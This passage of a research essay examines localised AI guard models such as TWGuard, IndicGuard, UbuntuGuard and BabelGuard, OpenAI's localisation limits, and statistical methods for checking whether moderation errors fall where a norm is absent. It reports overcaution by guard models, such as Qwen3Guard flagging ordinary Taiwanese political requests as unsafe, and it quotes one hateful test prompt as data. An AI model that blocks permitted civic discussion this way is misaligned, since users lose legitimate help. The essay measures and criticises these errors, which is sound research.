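One remedy is to train a guard model on examples from the place where it will work. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), of the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom, did this for Taiwan in *TWGuard*. They further trained Meta's Llama Guard 3 on about 16,000 prompts, most of them from users' conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and from post titles on PTT, a popular Taiwanese discussion board. They tested the resulting model, also called TWGuard, on 665 other prompts, 133 of them unsafe. They also trained two versions on smaller sets with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts.

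| Guard model | Misses among 133 unsafe prompts | False flags among 532 safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 58 | 14 |
| TWGuard | 8 | 1 |
| TWGuard, balanced training data | 5 | 5 |
| TWGuard, balanced data without machine-written examples | 3 | 9 |

Local training reduced both types of error. About 69% of the unsafe prompts that Llama Guard missed imitated the casual questions common in Taiwanese internet gossip. One asked how many more years it would take for homosexuals to die out, now that they could marry. A rule against wishing for a group's extinction is not specific to Taiwan, so in cases like this the training improved the proxy without changing the norm.

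A rival model's false flags look more like the result of a difference in norms. Qwen3Guard, in a strict setting that also blocks content it labels controversial, wrongly flagged 21 of the safe prompts, 18 of which concerned politics. One was a request for the chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and its possible implications for Taiwan. Chu and colleagues note that such requests are politically sensitive in some Mandarin-speaking regions but part of ordinary civic discussion in Taiwan. If people in Taiwan do not want a rule against them, most of these false flags came from enforcing a norm that is absent there. A looser setting produced only about a third as many false flags, but it lets through everything the model labels controversial, not just politics.

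The test was easier than real use would be. The researchers drew the test and training prompts from the same collection and labelled both by the same criteria. Automatic filters had already given most of the safe prompts low toxicity scores, and a language model had written about half of the unsafe prompts in the collection. The results show that TWGuard learned the annotators' standard, but nobody checked whether the Taiwanese public shares it. The local training did no visible harm on ToxicChat, a general collection of real chatbot conversations, where TWGuard's F1 score was 0.645, compared with 0.538 for Llama Guard.

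The best version depends on how much worse it is to miss an unsafe prompt than to flag a safe one. About 7% of the prompts in the full collection are unsafe, a share the researchers chose to resemble real conversations. In 10,000 prompts with that share, TWGuard would miss about 43 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 17 safe ones. The version with the fewest misses would miss about 16 and wrongly flag 157, so it is better only if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false flag. These estimates rest on very few errors, so the factor of five is rough.

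### When the local data come from somewhere else

Few places have a company that will collect thousands of local prompts, so most projects translate existing ones. CultureGuard, a guard model from 2025, was trained on English examples that a language model had adapted to other cultures. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reused part of that material for ten South Asian languages. The examples about religion, caste and regional customs were in Hindi, and the researchers machine-translated them into the other nine languages. A Tamil example may therefore describe a custom or a quarrel from Hindi-speaking India, far from where most Tamil speakers live.

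On average, IndicGuard's F1 score was about 0.056 higher than CultureGuard's. IndicGuard scored slightly lower on cultural examples than on general ones (0.85 against 0.87 for users' prompts, and 0.82 against 0.87 for a chatbot's replies). Bramhecha and colleagues do not break these scores down into false flags and misses, so the improvement over CultureGuard could come from fewer of either.

They do report that IndicGuard made no false flags on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests with alarming words. But the sample seems to have contained almost no harmless requests. The model was right on 100% of the safe prompts, 58.57% of the unsafe ones and 58.67% overall. If s is the share of safe prompts,

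$$100s + 58.57(1 - s) = 58.67$$

which gives a share of about 0.24%, or one safe prompt in roughly 400. The result is therefore almost no evidence that IndicGuard avoids false flags.

### Giving the guard model a written policy

Some guard models can read a policy along with the text they check, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the model. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested such models in ten African languages. It started from questions that experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders, had written to probe AI systems. One question was about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond. Other language models then wrote one conversation where the chatbot followed the rules and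 one where it broke them, and the guard models had to tell the two apart.

The experts therefore supplied the local topics, but GPT-5 wrote the local rules. The researchers used machine translation for the rules and conversations and discarded poor translations. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. CultureGuard and PolyGuard apply their own fixed categories, while the other three can follow a policy the operator supplies.

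| Guard model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion parameters | 95 | 81 | 52 |
| DynaGuard | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| CultureGuard | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| PolyGuard | 58 | 61 | 61 |

Translating the rules into the users' language made the results worse for both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI, but better for DynaGuard. Some of the loss may come from flawed translations, since native speakers checked samples in only four of the languages. But an organisation that wants local control over a guard model may have to keep an English version of its rules for the software, even if nobody it serves would read them in English.

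These scores do not show which type of error increased. If C is the number of violations caught, F the number of false flags and M the number of misses,

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{2C + F + M}$$

On a test of 100 conversations that break the rules and 100 that follow them, a model that misses 36 violations and makes no false flags scores 0.78, as does a model that catches every violation but wrongly flags 56 harmless conversations. Someone running a suicide helpline would choose between these models differently from someone running a political discussion forum. Abdullahi and colleagues report that most models missed more violations outside English, while CultureGuard and PolyGuard missed the most in English, but they don't report rates of false flags.

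*AfriGuard* (2026), a newer dataset for African languages, also relies on translation. The Grok 3 model wrote the responses in English, and annotators reviewed the scenarios, prompts and responses after they were machine-translated.

### Do written rules reduce both kinds of error?

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, avoided translation by working from official documents on AI in 13 countries and regions. GPT-5 extracted rules from each document in its original language, and language models wrote examples that broke or followed them. The researchers trained a guard model, BabelGuard, on 90% of the rules and tested it on examples of the remaining 10%, both with and without the relevant rule.

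| Text to check | Misses without the rule | Misses with the rule | False flags without the rule | False flags with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 35% | 23% | 16% | 9% |
| Longer requests with local detail | 44% | 28% | 6% | 4% |
| Replies from a chatbot | 73% | 58% | 1% | 0% |

This is good evidence that a written rule can reduce both types of error, even if the guard model has never seen the rule. BabelGuard still missed more than half of the replies that broke the rules. Supplying the text made less difference for rules that were part of its full training. In longer requests, misses fell from 8% to 3%, while false flags rose from 18% to 19%.

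Giving a model the rule does not guarantee accuracy. When given the rule, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 94% of the simple requests that broke the rule but also flagged 27% of the harmless ones. The harmless requests differed from the violations by only a few words, so they were a demanding test of whether a model was following the rule or just reacting to its subject.

Guard models with fixed categories missed far more. The model released with CultureGuard missed 41% of the simple violations and 86% of the longer ones. Some of these misses are expected because many of the regulations concern the development and deployment of AI, which general safety categories may not cover. A guard model can work as intended and still miss violations of a regulation it was not meant to enforce.

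The labels in BabelSafe also came from AI. Five language models judged whether each example broke its rule, and Zhao and colleagues kept an example only if at least four agreed. When native speakers checked a sample, their individual judgements matched the labels 82% of the time, and 73% of the time for chatbot replies. People might therefore agree with BabelGuard's answer in some of the cases counted as errors.

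More importantly, the rules record what governments require, and laws are weak evidence of what people want, as the Syrian and Jordanian definitions of hate speech showed. If a guard model perfectly follows a regulation against criticism, none of its flags will count as false under that regulation, even if most citizens want to allow the criticism.

### What OpenAI lets countries change

AI companies have to decide which rules a country may change. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out which rules can change in the localised models the company is developing with governments. In a pilot in Estonia, students use a version of ChatGPT that incorporates the local curriculum.

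Some limits apply everywhere. OpenAI says it will not let its models enable severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for manipulation, for targeted or large-scale exclusion, or to weaken people's participation in civic life.

OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of its facts. If a law requires the company to leave something out, the answer must disclose what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything added. These promises may therefore not cover a chatbot that a government builds on OpenAI's models.

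Differences in tone can be useful. In the joint government tests, refusals in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi tended to avoid a direct no, which would seem impolite. An assistant can also keep its facts the same everywhere and still give people different advice. A good travel assistant would tell any user, in any language, that crossed fingers mean luck in the United States and can offend in Vietnam.

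### Are the fixed limits one culture's norms?

The case for fixed limits resembles the case for minimum human rights standards on platforms, and it is stronger here because the partners asking OpenAI for local versions in this programme are governments. A government that persecutes a minority may also write the laws and claim to speak for local values.

Disclosure helps with a different problem, which is that users normally cannot tell when an answer is incomplete. If the answer includes a notice that the law required an omission, users can look elsewhere, and researchers can count how often such omissions occur in each country.

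Critics of universal standards ask who sets them. Abdullahi and colleagues want policies that give regions some sovereignty over what counts as acceptable, and Chu and colleagues object to communities "accepting boundaries imposed by dominant languages". OpenAI says it considers what its teams hear from people around the world, but its own staff write the rules. Staff also have to interpret several of the terms in those rules. A description of Taiwan's political status that seems balanced in Taipei may seem badly slanted in Beijing, and someone at OpenAI has to decide what ChatGPT will treat as balanced.

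The objection is much stronger against some limits than others. Hardly any society wants its neighbours to get help building weapons of mass destruction. Ideas of balance, privacy and manipulation vary more between societies, and a company that treats its own as neutral may overlook real disagreement. But a norm that starts in one culture can have supporters in many others. For example, a dissident in an authoritarian country may want protection from mass surveillance far more than the Californians who wrote the rule do.

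Localised policies can also come from outsiders or from a few powerful people. UbuntuGuard, TWGuard and BabelSafe did not survey a representative sample of the public about what it wanted.

The policy is also open to the opposite criticism, that it defers too much to local law. ChatGPT can still omit information to comply with a law as long as it discloses the omission. In a country that bans discussion of homosexuality, a gay teenager who asks about it might learn only that the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out. OpenAI promises easy access to safety-critical information, so what he learns would depend largely on whether OpenAI puts his question in that category.

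Local demand is the wrong test for some safety rules. The loss formula weights a miss by how much people in the place want the rule, which makes sense when the harm stays there. But someone who uses a chatbot to plan a terrorist attack may live in one country and attack another. Even if nobody in the first country wanted the rule, a miss there could lead to deaths in the second, among people who had no say in the first country's policy.

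## How can one test whether errors and absent norms coincide?

A test for overlap needs to measure both errors and demand for the rule in the same places. Sabadin and colleagues measured only errors, in eleven languages, and the ten-country survey measured only demand. Researchers should define the wrong, measure who wants a rule against it, count each type of error, and only then compare the results. Someone who already knows where the errors occur can too easily adjust the definition, or the cut-off for "wanting the rule", until errors and absent norms coincide.

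### Define the wrong without the local norm

If the definition refers to the local norm, some of the overlap will be true by definition. One way to avoid this is to ask raters about specific features of a post instead of asking whether it breaks a rule. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) does this with ten questions, which range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe the model that turns the answers into a score:

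$$\log\frac{P(\text{a given answer})}{P(\text{the next milder answer})} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau$$

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, and δ is how much hatefulness the question requires, which is higher for a question about genocide than for one about disrespect. α is the rater's reluctance to give harsh answers, and τ is the size of the step between the two answers. If raters in one country are more tolerant than raters elsewhere, their tolerance should change α and leave θ unchanged. Researchers can then apply one cut-off for θ everywhere.

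This test works only if raters from different places judge some of the same comments. Otherwise, one can't distinguish a tolerant panel from a mild set of comments. The original scale relied on 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. To link ratings across languages, bilingual raters would have to judge comments in both.

Using a language model as the rater everywhere would be cheaper, but it introduces its own errors. Sachdeva and Boudol tested nine models on this mostly English collection, and all nine gave harsh answers more readily than the median human. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group, the model's strictness differed significantly from its usual level. All nine were stricter about comments aimed at Muslims. If attacks on Muslims are common in one place and rare in another, the models' labels could create a difference in errors between them that the proxy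 did not cause.

### Measure demand from a separate source

Researchers should survey each group and include extra respondents from the group the rule protects, so that the majority's answers don't obscure theirs. They should not infer demand from complaints or removals, because people who don't complain may be afraid rather than indifferent.

Fear can also distort survey answers. A list experiment reduces this problem by hiding which statements each person agrees with. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "Platforms should remove attacks on this minority". If the averages are 1.8 and 2.3, about 50% agree with the extra statement.

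The method is much less precise than a direct question. With 1,000 respondents and a standard deviation of one in the counts, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question. It also gives only a group average, so researchers have to run it separately in each group they care about.

### Count false flags and misses separately

Researchers can estimate false flags by labeling a random sample of the posts the proxy flagged. Misses are harder to estimate because they are scattered among all the posts the proxy didn't flag.

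Suppose a list flags 10,000 of a million posts. Researchers label 500 of the flagged posts and find that 300 are harmless, which suggests about 6,000 false flags, give or take 400. They also label 5,000 unflagged posts, ten times as many, and find five violations. This suggests about 990 misses, but the estimate is much less precise: the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 320 to 2,300.

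Real violations can be rarer still. Tonneau and colleagues found 430 hateful tweets among 20,000 random tweets from India, but only 31 among 20,000 from Kenya. At those rates, collecting 200 hateful tweets would require about 10,000 random tweets from India and 130,000 from Kenya.

A test set written for the purpose avoids this labour but can give very different results. The models that Tonneau and colleagues tested had an average precision of 87% on HateCheck and 9% on random tweets. Part of the drop occurs because hate is rare in real tweets, so there are many more harmless posts to mistake for it. As a compromise, researchers can use a second detector to find suspicious posts among the unflagged ones, label a larger share of those, and weight the results to represent the full set of posts. They should still label some of the other posts at random, in case the second detector misses the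 same cases as the proxy.

### Compare each error with the right total

False flags can come only from harmless posts, and misses only from violations. The share of false flags in places that don't want the rule should therefore be compared with those places' share of harmless posts, and their share of misses with their share of violations. Here is a hypothetical study of six places:

| Place | Want the rule | Harmless posts | False flags | Violations | Misses |
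|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 100,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 2 | 77% | 100,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 74% | 100,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 700 |
| 4 | 22% | 100,000 | 900 | 200 | 100 |
| 5 | 18% | 100,000 | 1,100 | 200 | 60 |
| 6 | 11% | 100,000 | 2,100 | 200 | 140 |

Places 4 to 6, where most people don't want the rule, have 82% of the false flags but only 50% of the harmless posts, so the false flags are concentrated where the norm is absent. These places have 17% of the misses, the same as their share of the violations, so the misses are not concentrated there. Comparing the misses with all posts would wrongly suggest that the proxy catches violations better in places 4 to 6, which have fewer misses only because they have fewer violations.

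These shares show where one platform's errors fall, which is enough if the platform only wants to know where to change its list. But a single large country can dominate them, and they don't show whether the pattern would hold elsewhere.

### How many places are enough?

To test for a general pattern, researchers can compare the places' error rates and ask how often chance would produce so clean a split. In the example, the three places that don't want the rule have the three highest rates of false flags. There are 20 ways to choose three places out of six. If demand had nothing to do with false flags, each choice would be equally likely to contain the three highest rates, so the probability of this result is 1 in 20. This is a permutation test, and 0.05 is the smallest p-value it can give here. With g places in each group, the minimum is

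$$p_{\min} = 1 \Big/ \binom{2g}{g}$$

For four against four it is 1 in 70, and for five against five it is 1 in 252.

These p-values are one-sided, which is reasonable only if the researchers predicted the direction beforehand. Kulkarni, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing nested experimental designs*, point out that the smallest two-sided value for three against three is 0.1, and they recommend at least five per group. With groups of three, a single exception is also enough to spoil the result. In a test based on ranks, swapping the false-flag rates of places 3 and 4 would double the one-sided p-value to 0.10. With five against five, the same kind of swap would raise it only to 0.008. Researchers who test false flags and misses separately, and correct for doing two tests, need a p-value of 0.025 or less for each, which is impossible with three against three.

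Using the exact level of demand can help. If all six places differ in demand, there are 720 ways to match the demand figures to the places, so the two rankings would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching perfectly by chance alone. But a perfect match is unlikely when surveys measure demand with a margin of error of several points.

Kulkarni and colleagues offer another partial remedy for small experiments, which is to repeatedly resample the observations within each unit before shuffling the units. In a simulated experiment with six units, this method gave a two-sided p-value of 0.043. The resampling makes finer p-values possible but does not add units.

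### Why more posts cannot replace more places

Labelling more posts gives a better estimate of a place's error rate but reveals nothing about other places. Suppose researchers compare the average error rate of g places that want the rule with that of g places that don't. The standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{g}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{m}\right)}$$

Here m is the number of labelled posts per place, π is the average error rate, and τ is how much the true rates vary among places in the same group. More posts shrink only the second term in the brackets. With π at 10% and τ at 5 percentage points, the results are:

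| Places per group | Labelled posts per place | Total posts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 600 | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 4.1 points |
| 12 | 100 | 2,400 | 2.4 points |

Multiplying the posts by 100 hardly helps, while multiplying the places by four halves the error.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign whole hospitals or villages (clusters) to a treatment. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* calculates that, with five clusters in each group, no number of patients gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation if more than about 8% of the variation lies between clusters.

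Even a large sample of places may contain few independent ones. Neighbouring countries often share a language, a history and, on Meta's platforms, a slur list. If places 4 to 6 were all in Meta's Southern Cone market, their false flags would come from one list and one language, and the shuffle would wrongly treat them as three separate results. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated pairs of unrelated national traits that both clustered strongly by region. Ordinary regressions found a relationship in up to 77% of the simulations, instead of the expected 5%. The researchers also reanalysed 12 published correlations between countries and found that half were compatible with no relationship.

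Researchers can reduce this problem by pairing places that share a language and a list but differ in demand, and shuffling only within pairs. Five pairs have 32 possible arrangements, so the smallest one-sided p-value is about 0.03, compared with 0.004 for ten unpaired places. The test is weaker, but a shared language can no longer explain the result.

### Gaps between languages

Many audits instead report the gap between the best and worst error rates across languages. This gap is large even when a system is equally accurate in every language. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages, each with a true error rate of 10%. The average gap was 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language and 4.6 with 400.

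The gap arises because each measured rate varies by chance. With 100 cases per language, the standard error is 3 points, and the highest of ten such rates exceeds the lowest by about three standard errors on average. Quadrupling the cases halves the standard error and therefore the gap. Comparing more languages widens the gap, which averaged 11.1 points with 20 languages and 100 cases each.

The bootstrap, a common way to express uncertainty, resamples the data with replacement and recalculates the result each time. It works badly here because the measured rates already contain chance variation and resampling adds more. Since the gap can't be negative, the extra variation tends to widen it. In Sabadin and colleagues' simulations, the usual 95% interval never included a true gap of zero, and it included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time.

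Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem with the variance between groups, which uses all the groups and not just the two extremes. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people and a model that was 80% accurate for every group. Chance alone makes the measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points. None of the bootstrap intervals in 1,000 simulations included the true variance of zero.

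Subtracting the expected chance variation corrects the estimate but not its bootstrap interval, because each bootstrap sample contains almost twice as much chance variation as the original data. Lum and colleagues therefore also subtract the variation that resampling adds. Their corrected intervals included the true value 99.7% of the time when the groups were equal and 94.9% when they differed. They also tested a model that predicts income from American census data. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences between racial groups and between age groups in how many high earners the model identified, but the corrected intervals included zero.

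To check whether a gap between languages could be due to chance, Sabadin and colleagues recommend shuffling the outcomes between languages and seeing how large a gap results. Test sentences that come from the same template have to be moved together. By this test, HurtLex's gap in false flags is real, at 52.7 points compared with 8.5 expected by chance. PolyGuard's gap is 12.3 points, about the same as the 12.6 expected by chance. PolyGuard flagged the most look-alikes in Arabic, but one language could rank highest by chance, so the gap is no evidence that it treats Arabic differently in this respect.

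Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting a language whose error rate is 10 points above a baseline of 10%. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 800. Researchers need that many harmless cases and that many violations in each language. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a moderation system, reports a false-flag rate 8 points higher for items in no clearly identified language than for English items. But only 12 of the items in no clearly identified language were safe, so a single item could account for the whole difference. The 95% interval for their false-flag rate ran from 5% to 45%.

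### Does a listed word work the same way in two places?

A word can cause more false flags in one place than in another even if it means the same in both, because people in one place may use it more. Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare test scores between countries, so they check for measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in each group. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* describes the usual sequence of checks. The same questions should belong together in each group, the answers should depend equally strongly on the underlying trait across groups, and people with the same level of the trait should give the same answers on average.

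Differential item functioning is a failure of this kind in a single question. It occurs when people of equal ability in two groups have different chances of answering correctly. To apply the idea to a slur list, treat the presence of a listed word as the answer and the hostility of the post as the ability. The question is then whether equally hostile posts in two places are equally likely to contain the word. The table gives invented figures for the number of posts per 1,000 that contain it:

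| Hostility of the post | Place X | Place Y | Place Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| Insulting | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Dehumanising | 100 | 200 | 30 |

People in Y use the word about twice as often as people in X at every level of hostility. The list therefore makes twice as many false flags per harmless post in Y, but the word is about equally good evidence of hostility in both places. In Z it is no evidence at all. One can express the difference as

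$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = c + a\theta$$

where P is the chance that a post contains the word and θ is its hostility. The constant c reflects how common the word is, and the slope a is how strongly it indicates hostility. X and Y differ in c, but Z differs from both in a, which is zero there. For a slur list, a difference in a is the more serious problem.

The Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard check for differential item functioning, compares two groups at each level and averages the results. It could miss part of the difference between X and Z because the word is more common in Z among harmless posts but less common in Z among dehumanising ones. Researchers should therefore also estimate the slopes.

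All of this requires a measure of hostility that works the same way in both places. Test designers usually link two groups through anchor items, which they believe to be equally difficult for both. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) applies this method to translated tests taken by about 100 language models. Its anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. Of the remaining questions, 48% of the maths problems and 32% of those from a general-knowledge test differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. Questions about insults may well translate worse than arithmetic. Even with carefully chosen anchors, one must assume that the questions did not all become harder by the same amount in one language, because the anchors would not reveal such a shift.

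*A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) describes a method for researchers who have only one survey question, such as "How offensive is this word?" The method needs only the answers and each person's group. But it can't distinguish a group with more varied opinions from one where the question measures offensiveness less well, and the paper advises against using it when a longer scale is available.

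### Countries, cultures and changing norms

Country is a convenient way to group people for such tests, but people in the same country may not share a norm. In the five-country comparison of English posts, Lee and colleagues found that labels also differed significantly by race, gender and education. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) reports that ratings of hate speech fail tests of measurement invariance between age groups and between people with different personalities.

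Lee and colleagues also found that countries agreed less on their labels the more their cultures differed (a correlation of −0.66, p = 0.039). But this p-value treats the ten pairs of countries as independent, although they come from only five countries. The uncertainty can be wide even when a study covers many languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) compared 50 languages by the share of requests an AI system handled when it had to reach a fixed level of confidence. The shortfall compared with English tended to be smaller in languages with more digital resources. The correlation was −0.57, with an interval from −0.74 to −0.22 that allows for the choice of both languages and test items.

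Assigning posts to countries adds error. Tonneau and colleagues inferred a user's country from the location in the user's profile, which people can leave out of date or invent. Misassigned posts usually make countries look more alike than they are, which can hide a real overlap between errors and absent norms.

Norms and words also change after someone has compiled a list. The Kenyan word "tugeges" had acquired a broader political meaning by the time Meta's software removed a comment for it. If researchers compare errors from one year with a survey from another, they may put a place in the wrong group. If people in place 4 began to want the rule between those years, the six-place study would have four places that want the rule and two that don't, and even a perfect split would have a 1 in 15 probability of occurring by chance. The posts, the labels and the survey should therefore come from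 the same period as the version of the list under test. Sabadin and colleagues recommend renewing test sets on a schedule, and the survey of demand should be renewed on a schedule too.
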